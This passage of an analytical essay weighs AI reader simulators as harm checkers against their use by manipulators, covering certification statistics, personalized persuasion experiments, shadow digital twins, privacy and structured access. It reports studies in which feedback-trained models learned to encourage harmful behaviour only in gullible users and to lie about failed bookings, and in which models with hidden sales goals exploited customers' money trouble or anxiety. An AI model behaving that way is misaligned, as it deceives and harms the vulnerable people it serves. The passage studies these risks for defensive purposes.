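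When outcomes split evenly like this, kappa is a rough substitute for a correlation across texts. The r for a text's average effect could well be higher, because a single poster's verdict is a noisy measure of how persuasive a reply is, and the poster may have ignored a good reply for reasons no model could detect. But some errors were systematic. The models favoured replies that stayed close to the original post, while people were more receptive to replies that brought in new material. The models also agreed with each other considerably more than with people, so combining several models' verdicts would remove less error than a developer might hope.

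Errors like these can change which persuader looks best. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) asked people how strongly they believed a claim after each message in a conversation. They then built a simulated reader whose beliefs form a Bayesian network, a set of linked probabilities. A language model breaks each persuasive message into separate arguments, and the network raises or lowers the relevant beliefs. The language model then writes a reply that fits the new beliefs.

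Moore and colleagues tested six persuaders on the Bayesian reader and on two ordinary language models playing readers. Five of the persuaders were advanced language models, and the sixth, a naive persuader, just repeated that the claim was true or that it was false. The naive persuader ranked first against one of the ordinary simulated readers and second against the other, but last against the Bayesian reader. In one case, an ordinary simulated reader's belief that governments should have the right to censor the internet rose from about 3% to 92% under the naive persuader and barely moved under GPT-5.

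Common sense favours the Bayesian reader, but its ranking of the persuaders still needs testing on people. The three simulators had almost the same average prediction error, between 0.143 and 0.145, when Moore and colleagues compared them with real people who had started with similar beliefs. Another person with similar starting beliefs was a slightly worse predictor, with an error of 0.151. Simulators can therefore look equally accurate on average and still give different answers about the best way to persuade someone.

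In *Ψ-Bench*, Han, Du and colleagues (2026) tested simulated readers on debates from the same Reddit forum. They removed a real person's last message, had the simulator write a replacement, and had a judge model score how strongly the new ending suggested a change of mind. The scores ranked a successful debate above an unsuccessful one 66.9% of the time when the simulator had a profile of the person and 60.5% when it didn't, compared with 50% for guessing. When the judge scored the person's real last message instead, the figure was 96%, so most of the error came from the simulator.

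In a small comparison from the same work, five people and simulations of them talked to the same persuader, producing 50 pairs of conversations. The persuasive effect scores of the real and simulated conversations had a rank correlation of 0.45. This figure mixes differences between people with differences between topics, so it isn't a correlation across texts either.

Simulators seem to be worst at predicting when people will lose interest. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) used 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of whom paid. The simulator was given the start of a real conversation and wrote the customer's next message, and another model classified both that message and the real one. For customers who eventually paid, the classifications matched closely. For those who didn't, 25.1% of real messages expressed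 resistance, compared with 13.5% of simulated ones, and the simulated customers spent nearly twice as much time weighing up the offer. Telling the simulator that it could be bored or impatient mostly moved the error onto the customers who paid.

If a simulated reader is too receptive, a checker may overestimate the danger of a lender's sales message, which is a fairly safe mistake. But the checker could also overestimate the benefit of answer A, which helps the man only if he keeps reading and contacts the debt-advice service.

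### What a certificate needs

A developer who wants to limit harm to 1 reader in 10,000 has to rule out a reaction that most tests would never encounter. If a text harms a proportion p of readers, the chance that N independent readers all escape harm is (1 − p)^N. Setting this equal to 5% gives the largest p that a run of N harmless trials leaves plausible:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ 3/N.

If a text harms none of N readers, the developer can conclude with 95% confidence that the rate of harm is below about 3/N. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 readers, none of them harmed. At exactly that rate, the text would still harm 100,000 of a billion readers.

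A safe text can easily fail this test. If the true rate is 1 in 20,000, half the limit, the chance that none of 30,000 readers is harmed is only 22%. After one harmful reaction, the developer needs about 47,000 readers in total to establish the same limit. Each group that the certificate covers separately also needs its own 30,000 readers, so fifty groups would need 1.5 million.

These numbers assume that every harmful reaction counts. If the developer counts only harm that the text causes, some readers have to receive a different reply for comparison. *Causal Falsification of Digital Twins* (Cornish, Taufiq and colleagues, 2026) similarly treats assessing digital twins as a causal inference problem, since such models predict what follows an intervention. Suppose 1% of people who ask about such a loan would take it and gamble the money whatever they read. Showing that an answer adds less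 than 1 in 10,000 to that rate would take about 5.4 million readers in each group, even if both groups had exactly the same rate.

Running the simulator 30,000 times is much cheaper, but it bounds only the harm that the simulator predicts, so someone still has to compare those predictions with how people respond. A developer could follow up 30,000 readers who received various certified answers, but that would bound only the average harm across those answers. If one answer in 20,000 harmed everyone who read it, the average would still be within the limit. An assistant that searches for answers its checker will accept could then find such harmful answers more often than they appeared in the trial.

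Current simulators fall far short of this standard. Peng and colleagues calculate that their twins estimate a group's average answer about as well as a survey of ten people would, and averages are much easier to estimate than rare reactions. Simulated people also vary too little. In Park and colleagues' survey results, the spread of answers was 87% as wide as among real people for the best simulations, and 70% as wide for those given only demographic facts. If reactions to a text followed a normal distribution and harm began three standard deviations from the average, the best simulations would understate the harm rate about fivefold, and the demographic ones about 150-fold.

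Certificates with looser limits are more realistic. Showing that a text harms fewer than 2% of readers takes 149 trials without harm, and a developer can allow for the simulator's errors by rejecting any text predicted to harm more than, say, 0.5%. But this margin has to exceed the simulator's largest error on the readers and texts covered, which is hard to infer from its average accuracy.

### What a manipulator needs

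A manipulator can ignore most of the texts and readers that a certifier has to consider. In the earlier loan example, a lender could use a simulator whose predictions have a correlation of only 0.2 with real responses across texts. Sending the message it rates highest out of 1,000 would still raise the expected share of readers who borrow from 10% to 11.3%, or about 13,000 more borrowers per million readers.

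The lender can also check the result cheaply. If he sends the chosen message to 7,000 people and an ordinary one to another 7,000, a difference of that size will be statistically significant about four times in five. If the chosen message fails, he has lost little and can try another. A certifier who makes a mistake may not find out until people have been harmed, and perhaps not even then if nobody checks what happened to them.

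Some of the simulators' worst faults matter much less to a manipulator. If a simulator exaggerates every effect fivefold, its harm estimates are badly wrong, but it still ranks messages in the same order. He also doesn't mind if it fails for half the population, as long as it works for the people he writes to.

Simulators may therefore become useful to manipulators well before they can certify anything to a strict limit. Some evidence from finance suggests that they already help to sell things. *A bank tested AI customer twins for marketing* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes a test on about 330,000 customers in which a bank used digital twins to help personalise its messages. Response rates rose for two kinds of financial offer. But the bank compared the whole process with its usual messages, so the twins may not have caused the improvement.

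But the simulators' errors mislead manipulators too. The formula assumes that r is positive for the texts being compared. A simulator that rates the wrong kind of text higher can have a negative r, which makes its choices worse than random. A persuader trained on Moore and colleagues' ordinary simulated readers might learn to repeat itself. One trained on simulated customers might learn to press too hard, since 75% of the simulated customers responded to a sales pitch by weighing up the offer, compared with 45% of real customers. A lender with thousands of customers would soon see the mistake in its sales figures, but someone trying to shift political opinions gets much less feedback.

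A simulator may also add little to what a manipulator can do without one. In experiments described in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026), OpenAI's o3 persuaded people 66% of the time, compared with 45% for human persuaders, though it asked few questions about what its targets knew or wanted.

A developer who gives up on certificates could also use a weak simulator to reduce average harm slightly, and could check the reduction with trials about as cheap as the lender's.

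## Modelling a particular person: exploitation and the cost to privacy

Lowering average harm can still leave a few readers in serious danger. Answer A, which advises the man with the gambling debts against the loan and tells him how to block betting sites, stayed under the 2% limit both for people who had stopped betting (0.3%) and for people who still bet daily (1.6%). But some daily gamblers bet out of habit, while others are trying to win back what they have lost. Someone who lost money half an hour ago might respond to the advice to block betting sites by placing one last bet before blocking them. The table, whose numbers are all invented, divides 10,000 people who ask about such a loan into smaller groups, keeping the earlier averages.

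| Reader | Number of people | Chance of harm after answer A | Expected number harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has stopped betting | 9,000 | 0.3% | 27 |
| Bets daily out of habit | 800 | 0.5% | 4 |
| Bets daily to win back losses, no loss in the past hour | 160 | 1.5% | 2.4 |
| Bets daily to win back losses, lost money in the past hour | 40 | 24% | 9.6 |
| Everyone | 10,000 | 0.43% | 43 |

Answer A's average risk is within the limit both for everyone and for daily gamblers as a whole, but forty people face a risk twelve times the limit. In general, if the average harm rate is at most e, a group that makes up a share q of readers can have a harm rate as high as e/q. With a limit of 2%, a text could harm every member of a group that makes up 2% of readers and still pass.

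A further division might reveal a smaller group at even greater risk, and a developer who keeps dividing ends up with groups of one. Testing becomes impractical long before that. Showing that a harm rate is below 2% requires testing 149 readers and finding that none were harmed. To find 149 people like the forty in the table, the developer would have to follow about 37,000 people who asked about loans. The man can read the answer for the first time only once, so a certificate for him has to rely on predictions learned from other people.

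A developer could avoid finding out which group the man belongs to by sending only texts that are safe for every group. None of the 10,000 people would then get answer A, although 9,960 of them could read it safely. To keep sending it to those people, the checker has to identify the other forty. Personal data therefore lets a developer be less cautious without harming anyone, and the more useful an assistant is meant to be, the stronger the pressure to collect that data. But a checker that can identify people who have just lost money and want it back can also identify the lender's best customers.

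### Training that singles out vulnerable users

An assistant can learn to exploit such people without anyone intending it. Many developers are interested in training models on user feedback, such as a thumbs up or down after a reply. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested such training in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with a safety-trained Llama model with 8 billion parameters and had language models play the users. In each round, they trained the model towards replies the users liked and away from those they disliked, until user satisfaction stopped rising. The simulated users were in effect a reader simulator that supplied the reward.

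In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot about a problem, such as a temptation to take drugs. Most users rewarded sound advice, but some "gameable" users rewarded encouragement to give in. Each conversation came with a description of the user, which hinted that gameable users were gullible or depended on the chatbot, and that the others made their own decisions. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage them in harmful behaviour while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It also learned to target gameable users when details other than gullibility distinguished them.

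A model could please both groups of users by telling them apart, but not by treating everyone alike. Treating them differently also made the harm hard to detect. The model trained with 2% gameable users scored the same as before training on standard tests of toxicity and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Even an auditor who sampled users at random from that population would need 149 conversations to have a 95% chance of including at least one gameable user.

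Williams and colleagues found no reliable remedy. They mixed safety examples into the training data, up to three-quarters of the total, but this reduced harmful behaviour only slightly, even though the model's scores on the standard tests improved. They also used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, which helped in some settings. But in a ticket-booking task where the model had learned to lie about failed bookings, it learned to talk users out of booking instead when trained on the filtered data.

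The main weakness of this evidence is that none of the users were real. Williams and colleagues say that testing on real users would be costly and might raise ethical problems. They also gave the model a written description of each user, which made weaknesses easier to identify than they would be in a real person. However, an assistant with an individual simulator would have something much like that description.

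More recent evidence shows that some models will exploit a vulnerability when their instructions give them only a sales goal. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, tested 15 models as companies' chat assistants in 540 invented decisions, each with two options. They recorded which option a model recommended without a sales goal, then added a hidden instruction to get the customer to choose the other. For example, one model always advised an airline customer who was short of money to take a $420 refund instead of a $150 voucher. When instructed to promote the voucher, it recommended the voucher and gave the customer's lack of money as the reason.

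To test whether models exploited vulnerabilities or pushed an option equally hard on everyone, the researchers compared customers who disclosed a vulnerability with customers who stated the opposite. They measured how much the hidden goal raised the share of replies that used the customer's situation as a reason or as pressure. Across nine open models, the rise was 10.4 percentage points larger for customers who were short of money than for those who were not, and 6.7 points larger for anxious customers than for calm ones. When the researchers also offered the model points for success and told it to consider what the customer believed, wanted and feared, these differences grew to 15.8 and 11.6 points. The models didn't target every weakness, as they used a customer's lack of knowledge less than a customer's expertise.

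Twelve of the 15 models used distress or money trouble in this way. Among the exceptions, GPT-6.1-sol almost never pursued the hidden goal. GPT-5.4-mini sometimes did, but it advised a customer who was short of money against paying for the seat selection it was supposed to sell. So a model can also use this kind of disclosure to protect a customer.

Jiang and colleagues studied what the assistants wrote, not what customers did. They cite an experiment by Sabour and colleagues in which people took advice from GPT-4o models with a hidden objective. Participants' odds of choosing the worse option rose five- to eightfold, but they still rated the models as helpful.

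Neither the airline's assistant nor Sabour's advisers needed a dedicated simulator. When a person states a weakness outright, an ordinary language model can already exploit it, so a simulator of that person would add little. It would add more when the person hasn't mentioned the weakness or doesn't know about it.

### How much personal data adds to persuasion

Experiments that gave a persuader facts about its listener have produced conflicting results. Hackenburg's team found that such facts added less than half a point on a 100-point scale. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reports what looks like a large effect. In that study, 900 people debated a political or social question online for about ten minutes, against either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment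 status and political affiliation. GPT-4 with these facts had 81.2% higher odds of bringing participants closer to its side than human opponents without them.

That figure combines the effect of the facts with the effect of replacing a human with GPT-4. Without the facts, GPT-4's odds were 21.9% higher than the human opponents', a difference that could be due to chance. Dividing one result by the other suggests that the facts raised GPT-4's odds by about 49%. This estimate is based on 150 participants in each condition and is only just statistically significant (P = 0.04). Human opponents who received the facts did no better than those who didn't.

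Studies of personalized persuasion can easily mislead if they don't compare personalized arguments with unpersonalized ones. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) describes four experiments by Lin and colleagues on political persuasion. In the first three, personalization appeared to be the most effective strategy. The fourth added a control group that received arguments without personalization, and found no significant difference between the groups.

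The conflict also arises because demographic facts reveal little about what would persuade someone. In Park and colleagues' tests, these facts barely improved predictions of a person's survey answers. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) tested demographic tailoring in appeals for donations. Participants read six posts asking for money for cancer charities and could donate some or all of a 10-cent bonus. People or GPT-4.5 had written each post for a general audience, for the participant's combination of age, gender, politics and religiosity, or for a different combination.

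In the first experiment, with 658 people, posts for the right combination raised no more than general ones, and posts tailored to the wrong person raised less. In the second, with 642 people, posts for the right combination raised 13.7% of the bonus each, compared with 11.1% for general ones, a difference of about a quarter of a cent. GPT-4.5's posts were the same in both experiments, so better tailoring by the model can't explain the change. The new human writers, who wrote for people like themselves, may have contributed, or the change may be due to chance.

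People may also react against tailoring they notice. Yazan and colleagues asked 407 people whether to approve a budget that experts had recommended for flood defences in a fictional city. An AI assistant then argued against the experts. For some participants, it said it would explain the matter in terms of their work, studies or hobbies, and then did so. This tailoring alone made the assistant less persuasive, and so did a warm tone alone, but the two together did not. The most persuasive assistant had a neutral tone and didn't tailor its explanations.

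*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) found a similar early reaction when 992 people talked to an AI model about their relationships for five consecutive days. One version of the model had a summary of a long questionnaire about the participant, another remembered earlier conversations, and a third had no personal information. After the first session, people who had used either personalized version were less inclined to follow its advice. The version with a memory had nothing to remember yet, so its instructions to personalize, rather than the data, may have caused the difference. The gap narrowed over the following days. Personalization had no significant effect on how close people felt to the model or how many impossible suggestions they accepted from it.

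Hidden tailoring might avoid this reaction. *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 24 people wearing virtual-reality headsets each had four conversations with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against their opinions. In two of them, the model received the person's heart rate and pupil size, with instructions to infer their state and adapt to it without mentioning this. Participants moved towards the model's position in 53% of those conversations, compared with 26% of the others. Before they knew about the sensing, they also rated the sensing version 1.42 points more persuasive on a seven-point scale.

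The study had 24 participants, so such a large effect needs replication. The signals themselves may not have caused it, because the model was instructed to infer a state and choose a tone only when it had them. It also asked fewer questions and made more direct statements in that condition, which might persuade people whatever their heart rate. Giving the model another person's signals would separate these explanations, but the researchers didn't try this.

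None of these experiments shows how much someone could gain by predicting a person's weak points. The researchers mostly supplied background facts or told the model to adapt, and they decided who would meet the persuader and when. A lender can make those decisions himself. If he sent the same answer A only to the forty people who had just lost money, the share of recipients who borrowed and bet would rise from 0.43% to 24%. An average gain of 0.4 points from tailoring could also come from a 20-point gain for 2% of readers and no gain for the rest.

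### What an individual simulator has to know

A checker has to know that the man bets, why he bets, and whether he has lost money in the past hour to recognise that he is one of the forty. He might mention that he bets, but learning the rest would take a long conversation or up-to-date records from his bank or betting account. The developer also has to find out what people do after reading an answer, because a simulator can learn to predict borrowing and betting only from records of people's borrowing and betting. For the harm in this example, the developer would have to follow their transactions for thirty days.

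A simulator could use much richer records. *Cognitive Digital Twins* (Bonagiri, Sepúlveda-Arias et al., 2026) describes a hypothetical mental-health clinic that simulates a patient's reactions before changing his treatment, using therapy transcripts, prescriptions, sleep data from a wearable device, calls to crisis lines and patterns of phone use. Such records also contain information about other people. If the man writes that his wife doesn't know about the debts, the simulator has information about her that she had no say in providing.

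The simulator can also infer what he hasn't disclosed. Suppose three clues are each ten times as common among the forty as among everyone else: writing after midnight, asking how quickly the money would arrive, and asking the same question twice. If the clues are independent within each group, a person who shows all three has an 80% chance of being one of the forty, up from 0.4%. He has told the assistant nothing he would consider secret. One in five people who show all three clues would not be among the forty, but the system might still treat them as problem gamblers without their knowing.

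An accurate prediction can still rest on a false idea of the person. Bonagiri and colleagues give the example of a system that correctly predicts a patient's missed appointments but attributes them to low motivation, when he has trouble getting transport. He could easily correct a wrong address, but the system may not store a mistaken inference as a separate entry that he could find and change.

How long the developer needs data about a person depends on what the data describe. A record that someone lost money in the past hour is useless for protecting him the next day, so the system could delete it. But the developer has reasons to keep it, because old records help train a better simulator and let an auditor check why the system sent a particular answer. Deleting the records later might not remove what a simulator had already learned from them. An outdated model can also harm the person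 it describes, for instance if he stopped betting two years ago and the assistant still treats him as a gambler.

The developer's employees might have access to the model, as might a company that uses the assistant to serve its customers, or a buyer if the developer is sold. They wouldn't need to see the underlying records. An insurer with score access could ask how likely the man is to relapse, and a lender could ask which message he would answer, so deleting his name and bank details from what they see would protect him very little.

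If an accurate simulator of the man leaked, a thief could try a thousand messages on it and send him only the one that worked best. A stolen bank statement would show only what he has spent. He also couldn't quickly change what tempts or frightens him, the way he could cancel a stolen bank card. The simulator would gradually become less accurate as his life changed, but a thief who needs him to take out only one loan could use it straight away.

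### Shadow twins

Bonagiri and colleagues define a cognitive digital twin as a model of a particular person's thinking that someone keeps up to date and uses to predict or simulate that person, or to act for them. An individual simulator that someone keeps updating is one example. They call a twin a shadow twin if someone builds it without the person's knowledge or meaningful consent. The builder might use purchased data, records from an employer or a platform, or information from other people, and can fill any gaps with data on similar people.

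Bonagiri and colleagues argue that a main reason to build a shadow twin is to influence someone more effectively, by testing messages on it or finding when the person is most vulnerable. They recommend that regulators treat misuse as a normal possibility for such models. Their examples are hypothetical, and they don't measure how well a shadow twin would work. The evidence so far suggests that a digital twin built from scattered records would often be inaccurate. But a lender could still build thousands of inaccurate twins and write to the people whose twins responded most strongly.

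They point out that agreeing to share data isn't the same as agreeing to be simulated. They want separate permissions for collecting data, modelling someone's thinking, running simulations, acting on the results, acting in the person's name, sharing information with others and using it for new purposes. The man might let the assistant use his betting history to check its answers but refuse to let it test sales messages on a model of him. People could withdraw each permission later. But few people would understand, or even read, seven separate requests. One participant in Wei and colleagues' study knew that the chatbot was using their bodily signals but couldn't tell how.

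Bonagiri and colleagues propose that people should be able to challenge a prediction without proving in technical terms that the model is wrong. It would be enough to object that the model doesn't represent them, that it is out of date, or that nobody had permission to use it in that way. This goes further than existing legal rights to see and correct personal data. But a checker needs a way to handle mistaken objections. A man who insists that he no longer has a gambling problem may be right, or he may be about to borrow £3,000 to gamble.

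They also want people to be able to pause or restrict a twin, and to have it retired once it is outdated, unsafe or unwanted. They call for logs that record which data and which model version influenced a decision. The logs would help someone prove that a company had misused his twin, but would also preserve some of the information he wanted deleted. They therefore want strict limits on who can read the logs.

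All these rights depend on the person knowing that the model exists. They would help the man deal with an honest developer, but they would do little about a shadow twin a lender had built in secret. Bonagiri and colleagues acknowledge that safeguards inside a product can't stop outsiders from building a twin out of data that already exist about people.

### Designs that need less personal data

A developer could run the individual simulator on the man's own phone, so that his records never leave it. The assistant would send several drafts, and the phone would show him the one that its simulator rated safest. Small simulators already run on ordinary computers, although nobody has shown that one could predict a relapse. The developer could still learn about him from which drafts the phone selects. If drafts that mention loans are repeatedly rejected, for example, he probably has trouble with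 money. Hiding the selections from the developer would help only until he replied, because his reply could reveal which draft he had seen.

This design also makes misuse easier. Every phone would carry a copy of the general simulator, so anyone who could extract it would have its weights and could run as many searches as they liked. A thief or a controlling partner who unlocked the phone might also reach the man's personal model. If the developer never learns what happened to the people it advised, it can't check whether the simulator protects them.

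Differential privacy is a way to learn about a group while limiting what anyone can learn from one member's data. It works by adding random noise to a calculation. Let D and D′ be two sets of records that differ only in one person's data. A calculation M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set of possible results O,

P(M(D) is in O) ≤ exp(ε) × P(M(D′) is in O).

With ε = 0.1, changing all of one person's records can make any result at most about 10.5% more likely, so someone who sees the result can't tell much about what those records contain.

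Suppose a developer wants to count the people whom an answer harmed. A standard method with ε = 0.1 adds noise with a standard deviation of about 14. Among a million people who ask about loans, about 4,000 would be like the forty in the table, and answer A would harm 960 of them, so an error of 14 would hardly affect the estimate. Among 10,000 people, the answer would harm about ten of the forty, which is too few to estimate reliably with that much noise. The method therefore protects people with little loss of accuracy when the group is large.

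For a group of one, the definition rules out what an individual simulator is meant to do, because predicting a person accurately from his own records means depending heavily on those records. Suppose that, before any data is examined, the man is as likely to be chasing his losses as not. A calculation on his records with ε = 0.1 could then tell which is true at most 52.5% of the time, hardly better than tossing a coin. To be right 95% of the time, it would need ε of about 2.9, which allows a result to be 19 times as likely with one set of facts about him as with another.

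Developers could still combine the two methods by training a general simulator on many people's data with differential privacy and keeping each user's own records on his phone. That would protect the people in the training data but wouldn't prevent inferences about anyone else. If the simulator has learned that people who ask about loans after midnight are often chasing losses, it will infer that the man may be doing so, whether or not his records were in the data.

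Asking users directly requires far less data. The assistant could ask the man whether he has bet in the past month and explain why it is asking. He would then know what information it had about him, and he could refuse to answer. But the people who most need protection may be ashamed or may not see their betting as a problem. If half of the forty said they didn't bet, those twenty would still face a 24% risk. The man's answer could also be used against him, as Jiang and colleagues' tests show. A developer could reduce that danger by giving the answer to the checker but not to the model that writes the replies, though the checker's rejections could still reveal something about the answer to that model.

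With cautious defaults, the developer does not need to know anything about the man. The developer would still have to study people who are chasing losses, but could do so with volunteers, and would then send everyone only texts that are safe for that group too. Other readers would lose useful answers. If answer A led 5% of them to contact a debt adviser they would not otherwise have called, withholding it would deprive about 500 people in 10,000 of that help, to spare about ten of the forty. Different vulnerabilities can also require opposite answers. A blunt account of what the debts will cost might stop one man from borrowing and drive another to despair, so a developer who tried to protect both might have nothing left to send except an offer of human help.

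A developer could limit such defaults to subjects like debt and self-harm, where a mistake can be very serious, and give fuller answers to people who say the risk doesn't apply to them. This would restore much of the assistant's usefulness without keeping a lasting record of anyone's weaknesses. But a gambler who badly wants a loan would then have a reason to deny that he gambles.

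## Whether limits on design and access can contain the risk

Collecting less personal data protects the people the data describe, but the finished simulator can still help someone manipulate others. A developer can reduce that danger by building a simulator that predicts less or by restricting who uses it and how. Either limit also makes the simulator less useful for checking texts.

### Limiting what a simulator can predict

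A developer could train a simulator to predict only the harms on its list. For the man with the gambling debts, it would give the chance that he takes the loan and bets the money, but not whether he trusts the lender or has changed his mind about politics. This limit would hardly hinder a predatory lender, who wants almost exactly the response the simulator predicts, but it would make the simulator much less useful to a political campaign.

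The simulator is more helpful to someone with a different aim when that aim is closely related to the listed harm. Suppose its predictions have a correlation of 0.5 with texts' true effects on harm, and those effects have a correlation of c with the texts' effects on the response the searcher wants. If the simulator's errors are unrelated to the texts' effects on that response, its predictions have a correlation of 0.5 × c with those effects. In the earlier loan example, choosing the best of 1,000 texts gained 3.2 percentage points. The gain falls to 2.6 points if c = 0.8, which might describe a lender who wants people to borrow and doesn't care whether they gamble, and to 0.3 points if c = 0.1.

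Withholding an output also conceals little if another reveals the same information. Chiron, the model fine-tuned on questionnaires and experiments, gives separate outputs for a person's traits and for the answers they would choose. In a test on invented records, Ye and colleagues found that the trait scores explained about 94% of the variation in the predicted answers. Some overlap was inevitable because the questions were about the same traits, but outputs about harm and persuasion may overlap in a similar way.

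The main drawback for the checker is that a simulator of harm can't predict whether a text does any good. Answer A is worth sending because it leads some readers to call a debt adviser, but a simulator that predicts only harm might rate a blank page higher. Such a simulator also can't predict whether a reader would still endorse his decision after learning how the text had influenced him, so the developer would need another way to detect shaming and similar tactics.

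Another option is to restrict the simulator to one subject. A simulator for debt advice would be little help to someone selling fake medicine. The choice of subject matters, though, because people can profit from some harms but not others. A simulator that predicts only whether readers will misread the dose on a medicine label would help someone checking the label and be useless to most fraudsters, while one that predicts whether gamblers will borrow would help both checkers and fraudsters.

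The evidence on whether narrow training produces narrow abilities is mixed. Zhou and colleagues trained copies of a small model, each on one of five kinds of behavioural data. They measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting the words people wrote. A copy's perplexity on a kind of data it hadn't trained on was typically 1.5 to 2.7 times that of the copy trained on that kind. Chiron's abilities carried over better. It averaged 39.1% correct on four sets of questions that Ye and colleagues left out of its prediction training, compared with 31.2% to 37.0% for other models. But some of those questionnaires appeared in another part of Chiron's training, so this wasn't a full test of what happens when a subject is excluded.

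A general-purpose assistant would need a simulator for every subject. Conversations also move between topics. Someone may begin by asking about a loan and end by asking whether his wife will leave him, and a simulator limited to debt could not make reliable predictions about that.

A developer could instead model only populations. This would stop a lender from testing messages on a model of a particular man, and would intrude far less on privacy. Ye and colleagues show that part of the training can be done without individual records. Few researchers publish the individual responses from their experiments, so Ye and colleagues generated virtual respondents whose answers matched the published averages, spreads and effects.

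But this limit may hinder the checker more than the manipulator. The manipulator can still use a population simulator to find a message that works on many people, and personal facts added little to persuasion in Hackenburg's political experiments. The checker, however, needs individual information to recognise the forty people who had just lost money betting.

Finally, a developer can remove dangerous material from the training data. Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, removed cyberattack material before releasing the weights of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports growing fears at the time that more autonomous AI could accelerate hacking. The removal lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The previous model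 had scored 33%, so the removal reversed only about a sixth of the improvement. Much of a model's hacking ability probably comes from general skill with code, which Moonshot wanted to keep.

The equivalent for a reader simulator would be to remove records of how people respond to deception, threats and flattery. The simulator would probably keep much of its ability to predict those responses, because ordinary writing is full of people deceiving and flattering each other. The loss to legitimate uses would also be greater than it was for Moonshot. A coding model can write good software without being able to attack anyone's computer, but a checker trained without manipulative texts would be least accurate on those texts, which are the most important ones to reject.

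### Structured access

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) recommends controlling how people use an AI system instead of relying on what the developer leaves out of it. To prevent people from using a language model for medical diagnosis, for example, a developer could leave medical text in the training data but refuse access to anyone who wants the model for that purpose.

Under structured access, people can use the system as a tool but don't get the information they need to copy or change it. Use controls determine who may use it, for what purpose and how. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from escaping those rules by altering the system or building their own version. Shevlane argues that a developer needs both, and that they work best when the system runs on the developer's servers. Laboratories that make DNA to order already do something similar, in that they can screen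 each order without giving customers the machine.

Releasing only part of a system is a poor way to contain the risk. Microsoft researchers were worried about offensive replies from their chatbot DialoGPT, so they published the model without the code that produces its text. Shevlane points out that this left users with either no working chatbot or, if they found replacement code, a chatbot with no restrictions. A reader simulator presents the same difficulty, because any part that predicts harm can be used both by people who want to prevent it and by people who want to cause it.

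Keeping the weights private stops outsiders from retraining the simulator or running unlimited searches on their own computers, but it does not restrain the company that holds them. It also lets the developer withdraw a feature that turns out to be dangerous, which is impossible once the weights are published. However, anyone who wants to check a text has to send it to the host, perhaps with facts about the reader. Outside researchers also find it harder to look for errors, although Shevlane suggests that they could send the developer an analysis program to run on the private model. Hosting may be too expensive for a small laboratory, so Shevlane proposes a shared repository that would host many developers' models and decide who may use each one.

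If the checker returns verdicts instead of scores, a searcher can't use it to rank harmful texts but can still find them. This restriction is hardest on auditors, who need the predictions to find out whether texts with a predicted harm rate of 1% really harm 1% of readers. The host could give them scores for texts it has already sent to readers, which would let them test the simulator's accuracy without ranking new texts. Honest writers also get less guidance. If the checker rejects a charity's leaflet, the charity won't know whether to change one sentence or start again.

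**Limiting and logging queries.** In the loan example, allowing 12 versions of a message instead of 1,000 would halve the searcher's gain. An assistant that checks a few drafts of each reply would rarely reach that limit. Capping an account's total queries would be less useful, because an assistant with a million users needs far more checks than a lender testing one advertisement. Logs can reveal what a cap misses, such as a long series of small changes to the same loan offer. But a developer looking for its assistant's worst answers would leave a similar record, so someone has to ask what the queries are for. The logs would also contain private drafts and facts about readers, though Shevlane thinks hosts can monitor use in ways that protect privacy. Logging deters only people who have something to lose if the host identifies them.

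**Vetting users.** A host can give more access to users with a good reason for it. According to Shevlane, when OpenAI first offered its GPT-3 models, it allowed uses such as extracting keywords, banned spam, and judged uses such as writing social media posts case by case. Google limited a face-recognition service to recognizing a set of celebrities and restricted who could use it. A host could likewise refuse to simulate named individuals for most customers.

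Anthropic now sells one underlying model in two forms. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable's strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology allow the company to offer it to everyone. Organizations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos through verification programmes. In an earlier version, the safeguards passed questions on some topics to a less capable model. Anthropic acknowledges in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that they sometimes caught harmless requests, though they were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

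The host of a reader simulator could copy this arrangement by giving verdicts to everyone but scores only to approved organizations. That would keep out anonymous fraudsters, but vetting would be harder than in cybersecurity because the likely manipulators include ordinary businesses. A licensed lender would pass an identity check and has a legitimate reason to test whether customers understand its loan terms. The host would also need to know how the lender uses the predictions, but it usually can't see this. A long application would also burden a small debt charity more than a large lender.

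Critics of structured access object that it concentrates power in the companies that decide who gets what access. Shevlane replies that governments or independent bodies could set the rules, and that releasing a technology to everyone does not necessarily spread power evenly. Making handcuffs widely available, for example, mainly helps the police, because they have the right to arrest people. An open reader simulator might similarly help organizations with long customer lists and large advertising budgets the most. Individuals could download it too, but few of them are trying to persuade thousands of people.

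### The tiers for the interview-based simulations

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) applied this approach to the simulations of real people they built from two-hour interviews for *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*. They set two tiers of access: an open tier that provides combined responses to fixed tasks, such as General Social Survey questions, and a restricted tier that gives researchers who pass a review individual responses to open tasks. The team also audits use, requires users to agree to non-commercial terms, and lets participants withdraw.

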